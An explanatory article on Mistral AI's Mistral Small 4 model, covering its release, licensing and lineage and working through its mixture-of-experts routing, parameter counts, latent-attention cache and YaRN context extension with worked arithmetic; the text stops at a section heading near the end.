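# Mistral Small 4: the 119-billion-parameter open-weight model of March 2026

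## What is Mistral Small 4, and where does it come from?

Mistral Small 4 is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026. It takes text and images as input and writes text. Mistral designed it to handle chat, agentic coding and step-by-step problem solving, for which the company had previously offered separate models. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download and use it, for profit or not. The model has 119 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, but it uses only about 6 billion of them to process each word or piece of a word.

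Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, the other two at Meta. The company markets itself largely to businesses and governments that want to control their own data and AI systems, which they can do by running downloadable models on their own machines. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung Electronics, nearly doubling its valuation, to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). The company reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Small 4 is well below the top of Mistral's range. The flagship since October 2026 has a trillion parameters, according to Mistral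 AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*.

### Some basic terms

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next and adding a piece to the end. These pieces, called **tokens**, are usually words or parts of words. To make each prediction, the model mostly multiplies numbers that represent the text by its **parameters**, also called weights. Training sets the parameters by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them slightly to improve its predictions. They stay fixed afterwards. The number of parameters gives a rough idea of how much a model can have learned and a fairly exact idea of how much memory a computer needs to hold it.

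Mistral Small 4 is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only a few of the model's many parallel sub-networks (4 out of 128). In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token, so doubling the model's size roughly doubles the computation per token. The size of a mixture of experts is described by two numbers: the total parameter count, which determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count, the number of parameters used on each token, which largely determines how much computation each token requires. Mistral released models of both kinds in December 2025: three dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

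The **context window** is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any documents the user has supplied, the conversation so far and the answer in progress. Small 4 has a window of 256,000 tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its page on *Mistral Small 3.2*, equates 128,000 tokens with about 192 A4 pages in 12-point Arial, so Small 4's window holds about 384 pages, the length of a long novel.

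A **reasoning model** writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This tends to help with mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. It also takes longer and costs more, because the model must generate tokens for every step. Mistral Small 3.2, Small 4's direct predecessor, was not a reasoning model. Small 4 can answer with or without these steps, and the user chooses for each request.

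A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. When Mistral announced Small 3 in January 2025, it reported a score of over 81% on MMLU. Two testers can get different scores from the same model because the result depends on the wording of the instructions, the answer length allowed and other settings.

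Small 4 has **open weights**, meaning that Mistral has put its trained parameters online, so anyone can run the model, examine it or train it further on their own data. Mistral also calls the model "fully open source", which is a stronger claim. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open-source software is the best known, requires an open-source AI system to also come with its training code and detailed information about its training data. Mistral has disclosed about as much about its data as its competitors with closed models. European Union law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ down to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for Small 4 a C for transparency and a C for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed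 model, gets a C+ and a D+, while the Swiss model Apertus gets an A and an A+.

### The release

Mistral released Small 4 at the time of GTC, the yearly developer conference of the American chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's engineers had worked with Mistral to make the model run efficiently, and NVIDIA's website offered it from the first day. In the post announcing Small 4, Mistral also said it was joining NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that develop open models together.

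The model's full name is Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603, where "119B" is the total parameter count and "2603" is the year and month of release. The same model is version 26.03 in Mistral's documentation and "mistral-small-2603" in the API. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, is titled "Mistral Small 4 119B A6B", where "A6B" stands for 6 billion active parameters.

Sources differ slightly on the number of active parameters. Mistral AI's launch post, *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), gives 6 billion, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. The text of Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, and NVIDIA's page of the same name (2026) both list 6.5 billion. The sources agree on the total of 119 billion parameters, or 119.4 billion more precisely.

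People could get the model in several ways on the first day. The simplest was to pay Mistral to run it, through its programming interface (API) or its AI Studio, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. They could also download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, and run them with widely used free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp. NVIDIA let developers try the model for free on its own site and offered it as a software package for companies to install on their servers. Mistral's Hugging Face collection also has a compressed version that uses less memory and a small add-on that helps the model write answers faster.

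On the same day, Mistral released Leanstral, a model for writing in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* lists Small 4 as the base model of the Leanstral family. A second version, Leanstral 1.5, followed on 2 July.

### How "Small" grew

The name Mistral Small predates the design of Small 4. Mistral first used it on 26 February 2024, for a commercial model without open weights. The second Mistral Small, released on 17 September 2024, had open weights, but under Mistral's own research licence. Both had context windows of 32,000 tokens.

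Mistral Small 3, released on 30 January 2025, set the pattern for the next year. It was a dense model with 24 billion parameters, and Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, promising to use that licence for its general-purpose models from then on. To make it fast, Mistral gave it far fewer layers than competing models had. A token has to go through the layers one after another, so having fewer of them shortened each pass. *Mistral Small 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) reports a speed of 150 tokens per second. It also reports that the model performed on a par with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model nearly three times its size, and ran more than three times as fast on the same hardware. In compressed form, Small 3 could run outside a data centre, on a single RTX 4090 gaming graphics card or a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory.

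Small 3 was not a reasoning model. Mistral had trained it without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method developers usually use to teach a model to reason, and recommended it as a base for others to build on. Among those who soon did was the American group Nous Research, which had turned it into a reasoning model, DeepHermes 24B, by March 2025.

Two updates followed at the same size. Small 3.1, released on 17 March 2025, could interpret images and quadrupled the context window to 128,000 tokens. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025), it still ran at 150 tokens per second and fitted on one RTX 4090. Small 3.2, a refresh with the same context window, followed on 20 June 2025. Mistral AI released no new general-purpose Small model for almost nine months after that.

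| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3 | 30 January 2025 | 24 billion | 24 billion | 32,000 | text |
| Small 3.1 | 17 March 2025 | 24 billion | 24 billion | 128,000 | text, images |
| Small 3.2 | 20 June 2025 | 24 billion | 24 billion | 128,000 | text, images |
| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | 119 billion | about 6 billion | 256,000 | text, images |

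Small 4 has about five times as many parameters in total as the models it replaced, but uses about a quarter as many per token. A third is probably the fairer figure, because the older models' 24 billion parameters include the embedding and output layers, and Small 4 uses 8 billion per token when those layers are counted. Each token should therefore take less arithmetic than before, but the model needs far more memory, because different tokens use different experts and all 128 must be loaded.

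On launch day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), "Big new release from Mistral today (despite the name)," and noted that the download was 242 gigabytes. Artificial Analysis classes open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters as small and those with 40 to 150 billion as medium, which makes Small 3.2 small and Small 4 medium. Small 4 is nearly as large as Mistral Large 2, the company's 2024 flagship, which had 123 billion parameters, and not much smaller than Mistral Medium 3.5 of April 2026, which has 128 billion. "Small" now describes only the model's work per token or its price relative to Mistral's other models.

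Mistral withdrew Small 3 and Small 3.1 from its own service on 30 November 2025, and its documentation now directs their users to Small 4. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a tracker of the company's documentation, gave 31 July 2026 as the retirement date for Small 3.2, and on 25 November 2026 it still listed Small 4 as the only active model of the family. Anyone who downloaded the older weights can keep running them, but Mistral's minimum hardware for Small 4 is a set of NVIDIA data-centre processors. Among the current general-purpose models in Mistral AI's *Models Overview*, the natural choice for a single graphics card or a laptop is now one of the three dense Ministral 3 models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters.

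### What Mistral claims for it

Mistral made four main claims for the new model at its launch:

- **One model for several jobs.** Small 4 combines the abilities of Magistral (reasoning), Devstral (coding) and Pixtral (images), so users no longer have to pick a specialised model for each task.
- **Less waiting.** In a set-up tuned for quick responses, it takes 40% less time than Small 3 to complete a request from start to finish.
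- **More requests.** In a set-up tuned for volume, it handles three times as many requests per second as Small 3.
- **Shorter answers.** With reasoning on, it matches or beats OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on three benchmarks while writing significantly less. On one of them, a test of reasoning over long documents, Mistral reports an average output of 1,600 characters, against 5,800 to 6,100 for models from Alibaba's Qwen family with comparable scores.

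## How can a model with 119 billion parameters use only about 6 billion at a time?

About 97% of Small 4's parameters belong to experts that the model uses selectively, and each token passes through only 1/32 of these experts. Every token also uses the remaining parameters, which are roughly 3% of the total.

### One token in one layer

Small 4 processes text in 36 layers, one after another. A token enters each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning in context, and the layer adjusts this list in two stages.

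The first stage, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. In "the river burst its bank", it allows the numbers for "bank" to reflect the earlier word "river". Every token uses all of a layer's attention parameters. (Small 4's form of attention also compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, to save memory.)

The second stage handles each token on its own. In a dense model, the list goes through one large feed-forward network. Small 4 instead has 129 smaller networks. Of these, 128 are routed experts, and each token uses four of them. The other is a shared expert, which every token uses. Mistral's launch post and model card mention only the 128, but the shared expert appears in vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*.

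A small layer, the router, picks the four. The programmer NanoCode012 (2026), in *feat: add Mistral Small 4*, wrote out its steps in code to make the model work with the training program Axolotl:

1. The router multiplies the token's list by a matrix to get 128 scores, one for each routed expert.
2. It converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all.
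3. It keeps the four experts with the highest probabilities.
4. It divides those four probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The results are the experts' weights.

The four experts and the shared expert then process the list, and the layer combines their results:

output = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₄ are the chosen experts and g₁ to g₄ are their weights. The layer adds this output to the token's list and passes the sum to the next layer.

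A toy layer with four routed experts, two of them used per token, shows the arithmetic. Its lists have two numbers instead of 4,096.

| Expert | Router score | Probability | Weight | Expert's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24% | 0.27 | (0, 3) |
| B | 2 | 64% | 0.73 | (2, −1) |
| C | −1 | 3% | none | never computed |
| D | 0 | 9% | none | never computed |
| Shared | none | none | 1 | (1, 1) |

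A and B have the highest probabilities, 24% and 64%. Dividing each by their sum, 88%, gives the weights 0.27 and 0.73. The output is (1, 1) + 0.27 × (0, 3) + 0.73 × (2, −1) = (2.46, 1.08). Adding this to an incoming token vector of (0.5, −1) gives (2.96, 0.08). The parameters of C and D stay in memory, but the model saves computation by not using them for this token.

Before choosing four experts, NanoCode012's code can also sort the experts into groups, score each group by its two most probable experts, and keep only the highest-scoring groups. The default settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, part of a toolkit for training models, have eight groups of 16 experts and let each token use only one group. The settings file that accompanies a model can override these defaults, so the released Small 4 may not work this way. Limiting each token to one group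 reduces the number of ways to choose 4 experts out of 128 from about 10.7 million to 14,560.

Each layer has its own router and its own experts. Small 4 has 4,608 routed experts in total, and each token passes through 144 of them, plus 36 shared ones. The model picks four routed experts for every token in every layer, which adds up to 18,000 choices for a 500-token answer. *Mistral Small 4*, a guide for the website Analytics Vidhya (Mishra, 2026), incorrectly describes the model as picking the top four experts for a given task.

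### Keeping the experts busy

Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model. Without some extra measure, the router usually learns to send most tokens to a few experts, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Slicing and Dicing*. Only experts that receive tokens improve, so the router becomes even more likely to choose them, while the others take up memory and learn very little.

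The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training reduces and that measures how badly the model predicts text. The penalty grows as the load becomes more uneven. To calculate it, developers multiply each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router gives that expert, add up the products, and multiply the sum by the number of experts. With four experts and perfect balance, every share and every average probability is a quarter, so the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router instead sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4, or 128 in a model with 128 experts.

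A penalty that is too weak leaves the imbalance in place, while one that is too strong makes the model worse at predicting text, because the router sends tokens to unsuitable experts just to even out the load. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore introduced a second method, which adds a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the correction goes up for experts that received too few tokens and down for those that received too many. NanoCode012's code for Small 4 contains no such correction, which suggests that Mistral relied mainly on a penalty, but neither the launch post nor the model card describes how Mistral balanced the experts.

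Mistral's choice of method may not matter much with 128 experts. Li and colleagues tested a strong and a weak penalty, each with and without DeepSeek's correction. With up to 128 experts, none of the four combinations was clearly the best, although the weak penalty alone tended to do worst. DeepSeek's correction made models with many more experts worse, perhaps because its steps were too coarse for them.

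A router that balances load well on average still sometimes sends too many tokens to the same expert at once. Some systems cap each expert's tokens, commonly at twice its fair share, and let surplus tokens skip the experts in that layer. Others process every token no matter how uneven the load is, which gave a small but consistent improvement in Li and colleagues' tests.

### What an expert learns

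Developers do not assign subjects such as law or medicine to experts, though the word "expert" suggests they do. Any division of labour emerges in training, and the router chooses experts using a list of numbers that reflects a token's spelling and grammar as well as its topic.

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialize in. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some have found experts for broad fields such as coding or biology, while others, including the Mistral team that built Mixtral, the company's first mixture of experts, have found that experts mainly respond to surface features of syntax. The paper's own analysis supports a view between these two, in which an expert carries out a narrow operation, often within one field. One expert in the model OLMoE works mostly on legal and patent documents, where it makes words like "patents" and "inventor" more likely.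 One in the model ERNIE deals with linking words such as "and", "or" and "that". Experts' roles also vary by layer, with those in early layers tending to handle parts of words, those in middle layers grammar, those in deeper layers knowledge of a field, and those in the last layers formatting.

A more recent study, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), found experts with recognisable topics. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can label. They found one expert for the programming language Java and another for the parts of websites that users see. In mathematics, one expert dealt with geometry and another with arithmetic and polynomials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the Java expert's sampled features related to Java. The researchers sampled from the expert's dominant features, so the figure probably overstates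 how much of its work concerns Java.

These topics are much narrower than "coding" or "mathematics", and many experts have no topic in the ordinary sense. Small 4's experts may divide the work differently. Mistral's description of the model as combining reasoning, coding and vision does not mean that the model contains a group of experts for each.

### Counting the parameters

Readers can check Mistral's parameter counts from the widths of the model's layers. NVIDIA's defaults are 36 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers, an expert width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Mishra reports the same layer count, list length and vocabulary size.

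Each expert has three matrices. Two of them each turn the token's 4,096 numbers into 2,048. The expert combines the two results into one list, which the third matrix turns back into 4,096 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048, or 25.2 million, parameters. NVIDIA's file also lists a width of 12,288, but that is for dense layers, which Small 4 doesn't have. Experts that wide would bring the model to almost 700 billion parameters.

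Attention takes another 28 million parameters per layer, more than half of them in one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The embedding and output layers each have 4,096 parameters for every token in the vocabulary.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Total (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 36 × 128 × 25.2 million | 115.96 | 3.62 |
| Shared experts | 36 × 25.2 million | 0.91 | 0.91 |
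| Attention | 36 × 28 million | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Routers | 36 × 4,096 × 128 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **All layers** | | **117.90** | **5.56** |
| Embedding and output | 2 × 131,072 × 4,096 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| **Whole text model** | | **118.97** | **6.63** |

The total matches Mistral's 119 billion almost exactly, so the released model very likely uses these widths. Hugging Face lists 119.4 billion, presumably because it also counts the image encoder, a separate 24-layer network that this total excludes.

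The count also explains most of the published figures for active parameters. Mistral's figure of 6 billion is 5.56 billion rounded up, and excludes the embedding and output layers. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on language models by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives 6.63 billion, which is the count with both layers. The 6.5 billion on Mistral's model card is probably a rougher version of the same number.

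Mistral's other figure, 8 billion with the embedding and output layers, does not match this count. To get from 5.56 to 8 billion, these layers would need more than twice as many parameters as they have. Adding the image encoder too brings the total only to about 7 billion. Someone may have added the two layers to the model card's 6.5 billion, which seems to include them already. That would give 7.6 billion, which rounds to 8 billion. This is a guess, and Mistral has published no breakdown to check it against.

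If 6.63 billion is correct, Small 4 uses a little over a quarter as many parameters per token as the 24-billion-parameter models it replaced. Mistral's figure of 8 billion would make it a third. Even 6.63 billion is slightly high, because it counts the whole embedding layer, a table of 537 million parameters from which the model looks up only one row per token. Without that table, the figure is 6.1 billion.

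### From 8 experts to 128

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023, had only eight experts per layer and used two of them for each token. It had 45 billion parameters in total, rather than the 56 billion (eight times 7 billion) that its name suggests, because only the feed-forward networks came in eight versions. According to Hugging Face's *Mixtral*, each token took as much computation as in a dense model with 14 billion parameters.

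Mixtral's experts were also much larger. A settings file on Hugging Face for a model derived from Mixtral lists an expert width of 14,336, seven times Small 4's, so each expert has 176 million parameters. A token used about 352 million expert parameters in each of Mixtral's layers, compared with 126 million in each of Small 4's, including the shared expert. Small 4 has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Mixtral in total but needs less than half the computation per token.

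Small 4 uses 5.6% of its parameters for each token, which is close to the share in Mistral's larger models. Mistral Large 3 uses 6%, and Mistral Large 4 uses 5%.

Several other developers released models of around 120 billion parameters in 2026. The figures for them below come from Raschka.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
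| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 45 billion | about 14 billion | 31% | 2 of 8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion | 6.6 billion | 5.6% | 4 of 128 |
| Poolside's 118B Laguna model | July 2026 | 118 billion | 8 billion | 6.8% | 10 of 256 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | August 2026 | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.1% | 8 of 512 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super with vision | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | 10% | 22 of 512 |

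All four 2026 models in the table also have a shared expert. Small 4 is near the low end for active parameters, with about half as many as NVIDIA's model, and it has the fewest experts to choose from. But its layout is not unusual. MiniMax M3, a 428-billion-parameter model from June 2026, also uses 4 of 128 routed experts and one shared expert.

### Many small experts or a few large ones

A developer can divide a fixed number of parameters into a few large experts or many small ones. Smaller experts allow finer combinations, because a token can use more of them for the same amount of computation. *SonicMoE* (Guo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a trend towards more, smaller experts, which improves quality for a given amount of computation.

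Li and colleagues ran the most thorough test, training more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. They varied the number and the size of experts separately, whereas earlier studies had mostly changed both together. They also kept the computation per token the same, so a model with experts half as wide used twice as many.

More experts always helped, even when a model had 128 times as many expert parameters as it used per token. The gain came from the additional parameters rather than from splitting the network. When the researchers split a dense feed-forward network into smaller, always-active pieces, the model got worse. The exceptions were models with 10 or 20 million active parameters, which did no better with experts than dense models did, apparently because they had too little training data. From 50 million upwards, even badly configured mixtures of experts often beat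 dense models.

The best size for an expert hardly depended on how many experts there were. It depended on the number of active parameters, and larger models did better with relatively smaller experts. Li and colleagues measured size as a fraction of the usual width of a dense feed-forward network, which is four times the length of the token's list:

| Active parameters | Best expert size |
|---|---|
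| 50 million | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 110 million | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| 300 million | 1/8 or smaller |

Small 4's experts are 1/8 on this scale (2,048 out of 16,384). It has almost 20 times as many active parameters as the largest models in the table, so if the trend holds, even smaller experts might have worked better. That is a long extrapolation, though, and Li and colleagues warn that rules from small models often fail at larger scales. They advise choosing the expert size first, based on the number of active parameters, and then adding as many experts as memory allows.

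Adding experts can make a language model better without making it improve faster as it grows. A model's errors typically fall along a predictable curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, identifies conditions in which extra experts lower this curve by a roughly constant factor without making it steeper.

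Very small experts use hardware inefficiently. Guo and colleagues point out that small experts require more data movement for each calculation, so the processor spends more time waiting, and that they take up more memory during training. Having many experts also wastes computation. Processors handle tokens in fixed-size blocks, and when an expert receives only a few tokens, the system fills the rest of the block with padding and computes that too. Mistral may have accepted somewhat larger experts to make better use of the hardware, though it has not explained the choice.

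The shared expert is harder to justify from this research. It is meant to learn, once, the processing that is useful for every token, so that the routed experts are free for other things. Li and colleagues tried shared experts of three sizes in many configurations, and the models did the same or slightly worse each time. The OLMoE team had also found that shared experts did harm, while a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues concluded that they were essential. Li and colleagues' models were all far smaller than Small 4, so the question remains open at its scale. Small 4's shared experts account for 0.9 billion of the 5.56 billion parameters that its layers use per token. For the same amount of computation, Mistral could have let each token use a fifth routed expert instead.

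## How does it keep 256,000 tokens in memory?

Small 4 stores 320 numbers per layer for each earlier token, while a conventional design with the same attention heads would store 8,192. When the context window is full, these numbers take up about 5.6 GiB (1 GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes), in addition to the memory for the parameters.

### Queries, keys and values

In the attention stage of each layer, the model turns every token's list of 4,096 numbers into three kinds of shorter list. Roughly, a **query** represents the kind of information to look for in the text so far, a **key** represents the kind of information the token can provide to other tokens, and a **value** holds the information it passes on.

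To update a token, the model compares that token's query with its key and the keys of all earlier tokens. For each key, the model multiplies the query and key number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

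Suppose the text is just "river burst bank", and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Each key has four numbers, so the model divides each sum by 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 67% | (3, 0) |
| burst | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 1 | 24% | (0, 2) |
| bank | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 9% | (1, 1) |

The result is about (2.1, 0.6), which comes mostly from "river".

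Small 4 does this 32 times in parallel in each layer. Each of these **heads** has its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can pick up different relationships between words.

### Why the store grows

To write each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. A token's keys and values never change, because they depend only on the text up to that token, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the **KV cache**. It doesn't keep queries, because the model uses each one only once.

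When a user submits a document, the model first adds an entry to the cache for each of the document's tokens. It then adds another for each token it writes, so a text twice as long needs a cache twice as large. A server needs a separate cache for every conversation, but all conversations can share one copy of the parameters.

In the original form of attention, every head stores its own keys and values. Small 4 has 32 heads per layer, with keys and values of 128 numbers each, so each token would need 32 × (128 + 128), or 8,192, numbers per layer. At two bytes per number and 36 layers, each token would take 576 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes), and a full window would take 144 GiB, more than the model's parameters take at one byte each.

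Small 3 and its updates used a remedy called grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. A settings file on Hugging Face for a model built on Small 3 lists 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is still the most popular approach. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 96 models that use it or a close relative among the 138 in his gallery. Another 36, including Small 4 and Mistral Large 3, use multi-head latent attention or a variant of it.

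### Multi-head latent attention, step by step

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024. It stores one compressed list per token, from which the model can produce the keys and values for all heads. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps, and NVIDIA's default settings supply the widths for Small 4:

1. **Compress.** The model multiplies the token's 4,096 numbers by a learned matrix to get 256 numbers, called the latent vector.
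2. **Add the position.** A second matrix produces another 64 numbers, which the model adjusts according to the token's place in the text. All 32 heads share this position key.
3. **Store.** The cache keeps these 256 + 64 = 320 numbers and nothing else.
4. **Expand.** When a later token needs them, further matrices turn the latent vector into 64 key numbers and 128 value numbers for each head. Attaching the position key brings each head's key to 128 numbers.
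5. **Attend.** Each head compares queries with keys and combines the values as usual.

A list of 256 numbers can't represent every possible combination of keys and values for 32 heads, but the model learns during training to represent the useful ones. DeepSeek reports that MLA performs about as well as the original form of attention. Small 4's latent vector is half as long as DeepSeek-V3's, which has 512 numbers, and Mistral has not published a comparison showing whether this reduces accuracy.

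Expanding every stored token each time the model writes a new one would be slow, so the software usually rearranges the calculation. If *c* is a stored latent vector, *W* the matrix that expands it into a head's key and *q* the query, then

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

where Wᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. The software can apply the matrix to the query once and compare the result directly with every stored vector. As *AMLA* (2025) explains, it can treat the values similarly, by combining the compressed vectors first and expanding only the result. The output is the same. Each comparison involves 320 numbers instead of 128, so the processor does more arithmetic, but it reads much less data from memory.

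The position key is separate because of this shortcut. The adjustment for position is different for every stored token. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) points out that if the model applied this adjustment to the expanded keys, it would come between *W* and *c*, and no single matrix could be moved over to the query. Keeping position in its own 64 numbers keeps the adjustment out of the rest of the key.

### The memory sum

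Small 4's cache takes 22.5 KiB per token (36 layers × 320 numbers × 2 bytes = 23,040 bytes). Small 3.1's cache takes 160 KiB per token (40 layers × 8 sets × 256 numbers × 2 bytes).

| | Small 3.1 | Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per token in each layer | 2,048 | 320 |
| Layers | 40 | 36 |
| Cache per token | 160 KiB | 22.5 KiB |
| Cache for 128,000 tokens | 19.5 GiB | 2.7 GiB |
| Cache for 262,144 tokens | 40 GiB (beyond its window) | 5.6 GiB |

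Almost all the saving comes from MLA. With 36 layers and Small 3.1's attention, Small 4 would still need 144 KiB per token.

This calculation uses NVIDIA's default widths, which could differ from those of the released model. The total parameter count doesn't help check them, because doubling the length of the latent vector would add less than 0.1 billion parameters. But Raschka also lists 22.5 KiB for Small 4, and he checked the values in his gallery against the models' published settings.

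Actual memory use depends on the software. Raschka assumes two bytes per number and leaves out padding and temporary buffers. Software that stores the expanded keys and values would lose the benefit of MLA. If two NVIDIA H200 processors run out of memory at the full window, vLLM's guide advises cutting the window to 131,072 or 65,536 tokens. A single 5.6 GiB cache is small compared with the parameters, so the shortage probably arises when a server handles many long requests at once. The caches for ten full windows would take 56 GiB.

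Some models of similar size have even smaller caches. According to Raschka, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super with vision needs 8 KiB per token and Ling 3.0 Flash needs 7.9 KiB. Both use ordinary attention or MLA in only a few layers, and their other layers keep a running record that doesn't grow with the text. Poolside's 118B Laguna model is listed at 192 KiB per token, but three quarters of its layers need only recent tokens, so the software can discard most of those layers' older entries.

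MLA shrinks the cache but doesn't reduce the number of attention scores the model computes. With a full window, Small 4 computes about 302 million scores for each new token (262,144 tokens × 32 heads × 36 layers). Mistral Large 4 also uses MLA, but it first selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens and applies full attention only to those.

### Stretching the window with YaRN

The model needs room for 262,144 tokens, and it also has to work correctly at positions that far into a text. According to vLLM's guide, Small 4 starts from a base of about 8,000 tokens and extends it with a method called YaRN.

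Small 4 represents a token's position by rotation. It treats the 64 numbers of the position key as 32 pairs, each a point on a flat surface, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. It rotates the query in the same way. The score then depends on the difference between the two angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while others rotate slowly and distinguish distant parts of the text.

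Models that use this method usually fail on texts longer than those in their training. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the slowest pairs, which don't complete a full turn within the training length and so, in a longer text, reach angles that didn't occur in training. An earlier solution slowed all pairs by the same factor, but this made the order of neighbouring words harder to distinguish, and the models' output got worse beyond a factor of about 8.

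YaRN treats the pairs differently depending on how many turns they make within the original window:

- It leaves pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged.
- It slows pairs that make less than one turn by the full factor, which is 128 for Small 4.
- For pairs in between, it mixes the original and the slowed speed, giving more weight to the original speed the more turns a pair makes.

The thresholds of 32 and 1 are the ones Peng and colleagues found to work for Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek used them too. NVIDIA's defaults don't include Small 4's rotation speeds. With the speeds in the YaRN paper, three of the 32 pairs would change as follows:

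| Pair | Tokens per turn before | Turns in 8,192 tokens | Tokens per turn after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 6.3 | 1,304 | 6.3 |
| Middle | 628 | 13 | about 1,600 |
| Slowest | about 47,000 | 0.17 | about 6 million |

After a million tokens, the slowest pair has turned no further than it previously did after 8,192.

Attention also tends to spread more thinly over a longer text. YaRN counteracts this by multiplying all scores by a constant, which makes the highest ones stand out more. For a factor of 128, the paper's formula gives a constant of about 2.2. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model*, Small 4 also scales the position part of each query by an amount that depends on the token's position, an adjustment borrowed from Meta's Llama 4.

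Developers usually follow these changes with some training on long texts. DeepSeek trained V3 for 1,000 steps on texts of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on texts of 128,000, which took about 4% of the model's total computing time. Mistral has not disclosed the length of the texts it used to train Small 4.

### A million positions, but 256,000 recommended

Small 4's settings allow 1,048,576 positions, four times the window that Mistral recommends. That number is the base, 8,192, multiplied by the YaRN factor, 128. It may be there mainly to keep the settings consistent with each other. The forum thread *HF transformers config issue for Mistral-Large-3 models* explains that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, divides the maximum number of positions by the base and compares the result with the factor.

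A window of 262,144 tokens needs a factor of only 32, so Mistral stretched the positions further than its recommendation requires. DeepSeek-V3 has a smaller margin. Its settings stretch 4,000 tokens by a factor of 40, to about 160,000, but DeepSeek trained and tested the model only up to 128,000.

Accuracy is a more plausible reason than memory for Mistral's lower figure. A million tokens would take 22.5 GiB, only slightly more than Small 3.1 needs for its full window, so memory is unlikely to be the reason. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested models on texts longer than those used to train them. In one set of tests, accuracy with ordinary YaRN fell from 89.1% to 44.1% as the texts grew. With a randomized version, accuracy was higher but still fell from 96.0% to 68.8%.

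### What fits and what the model can use

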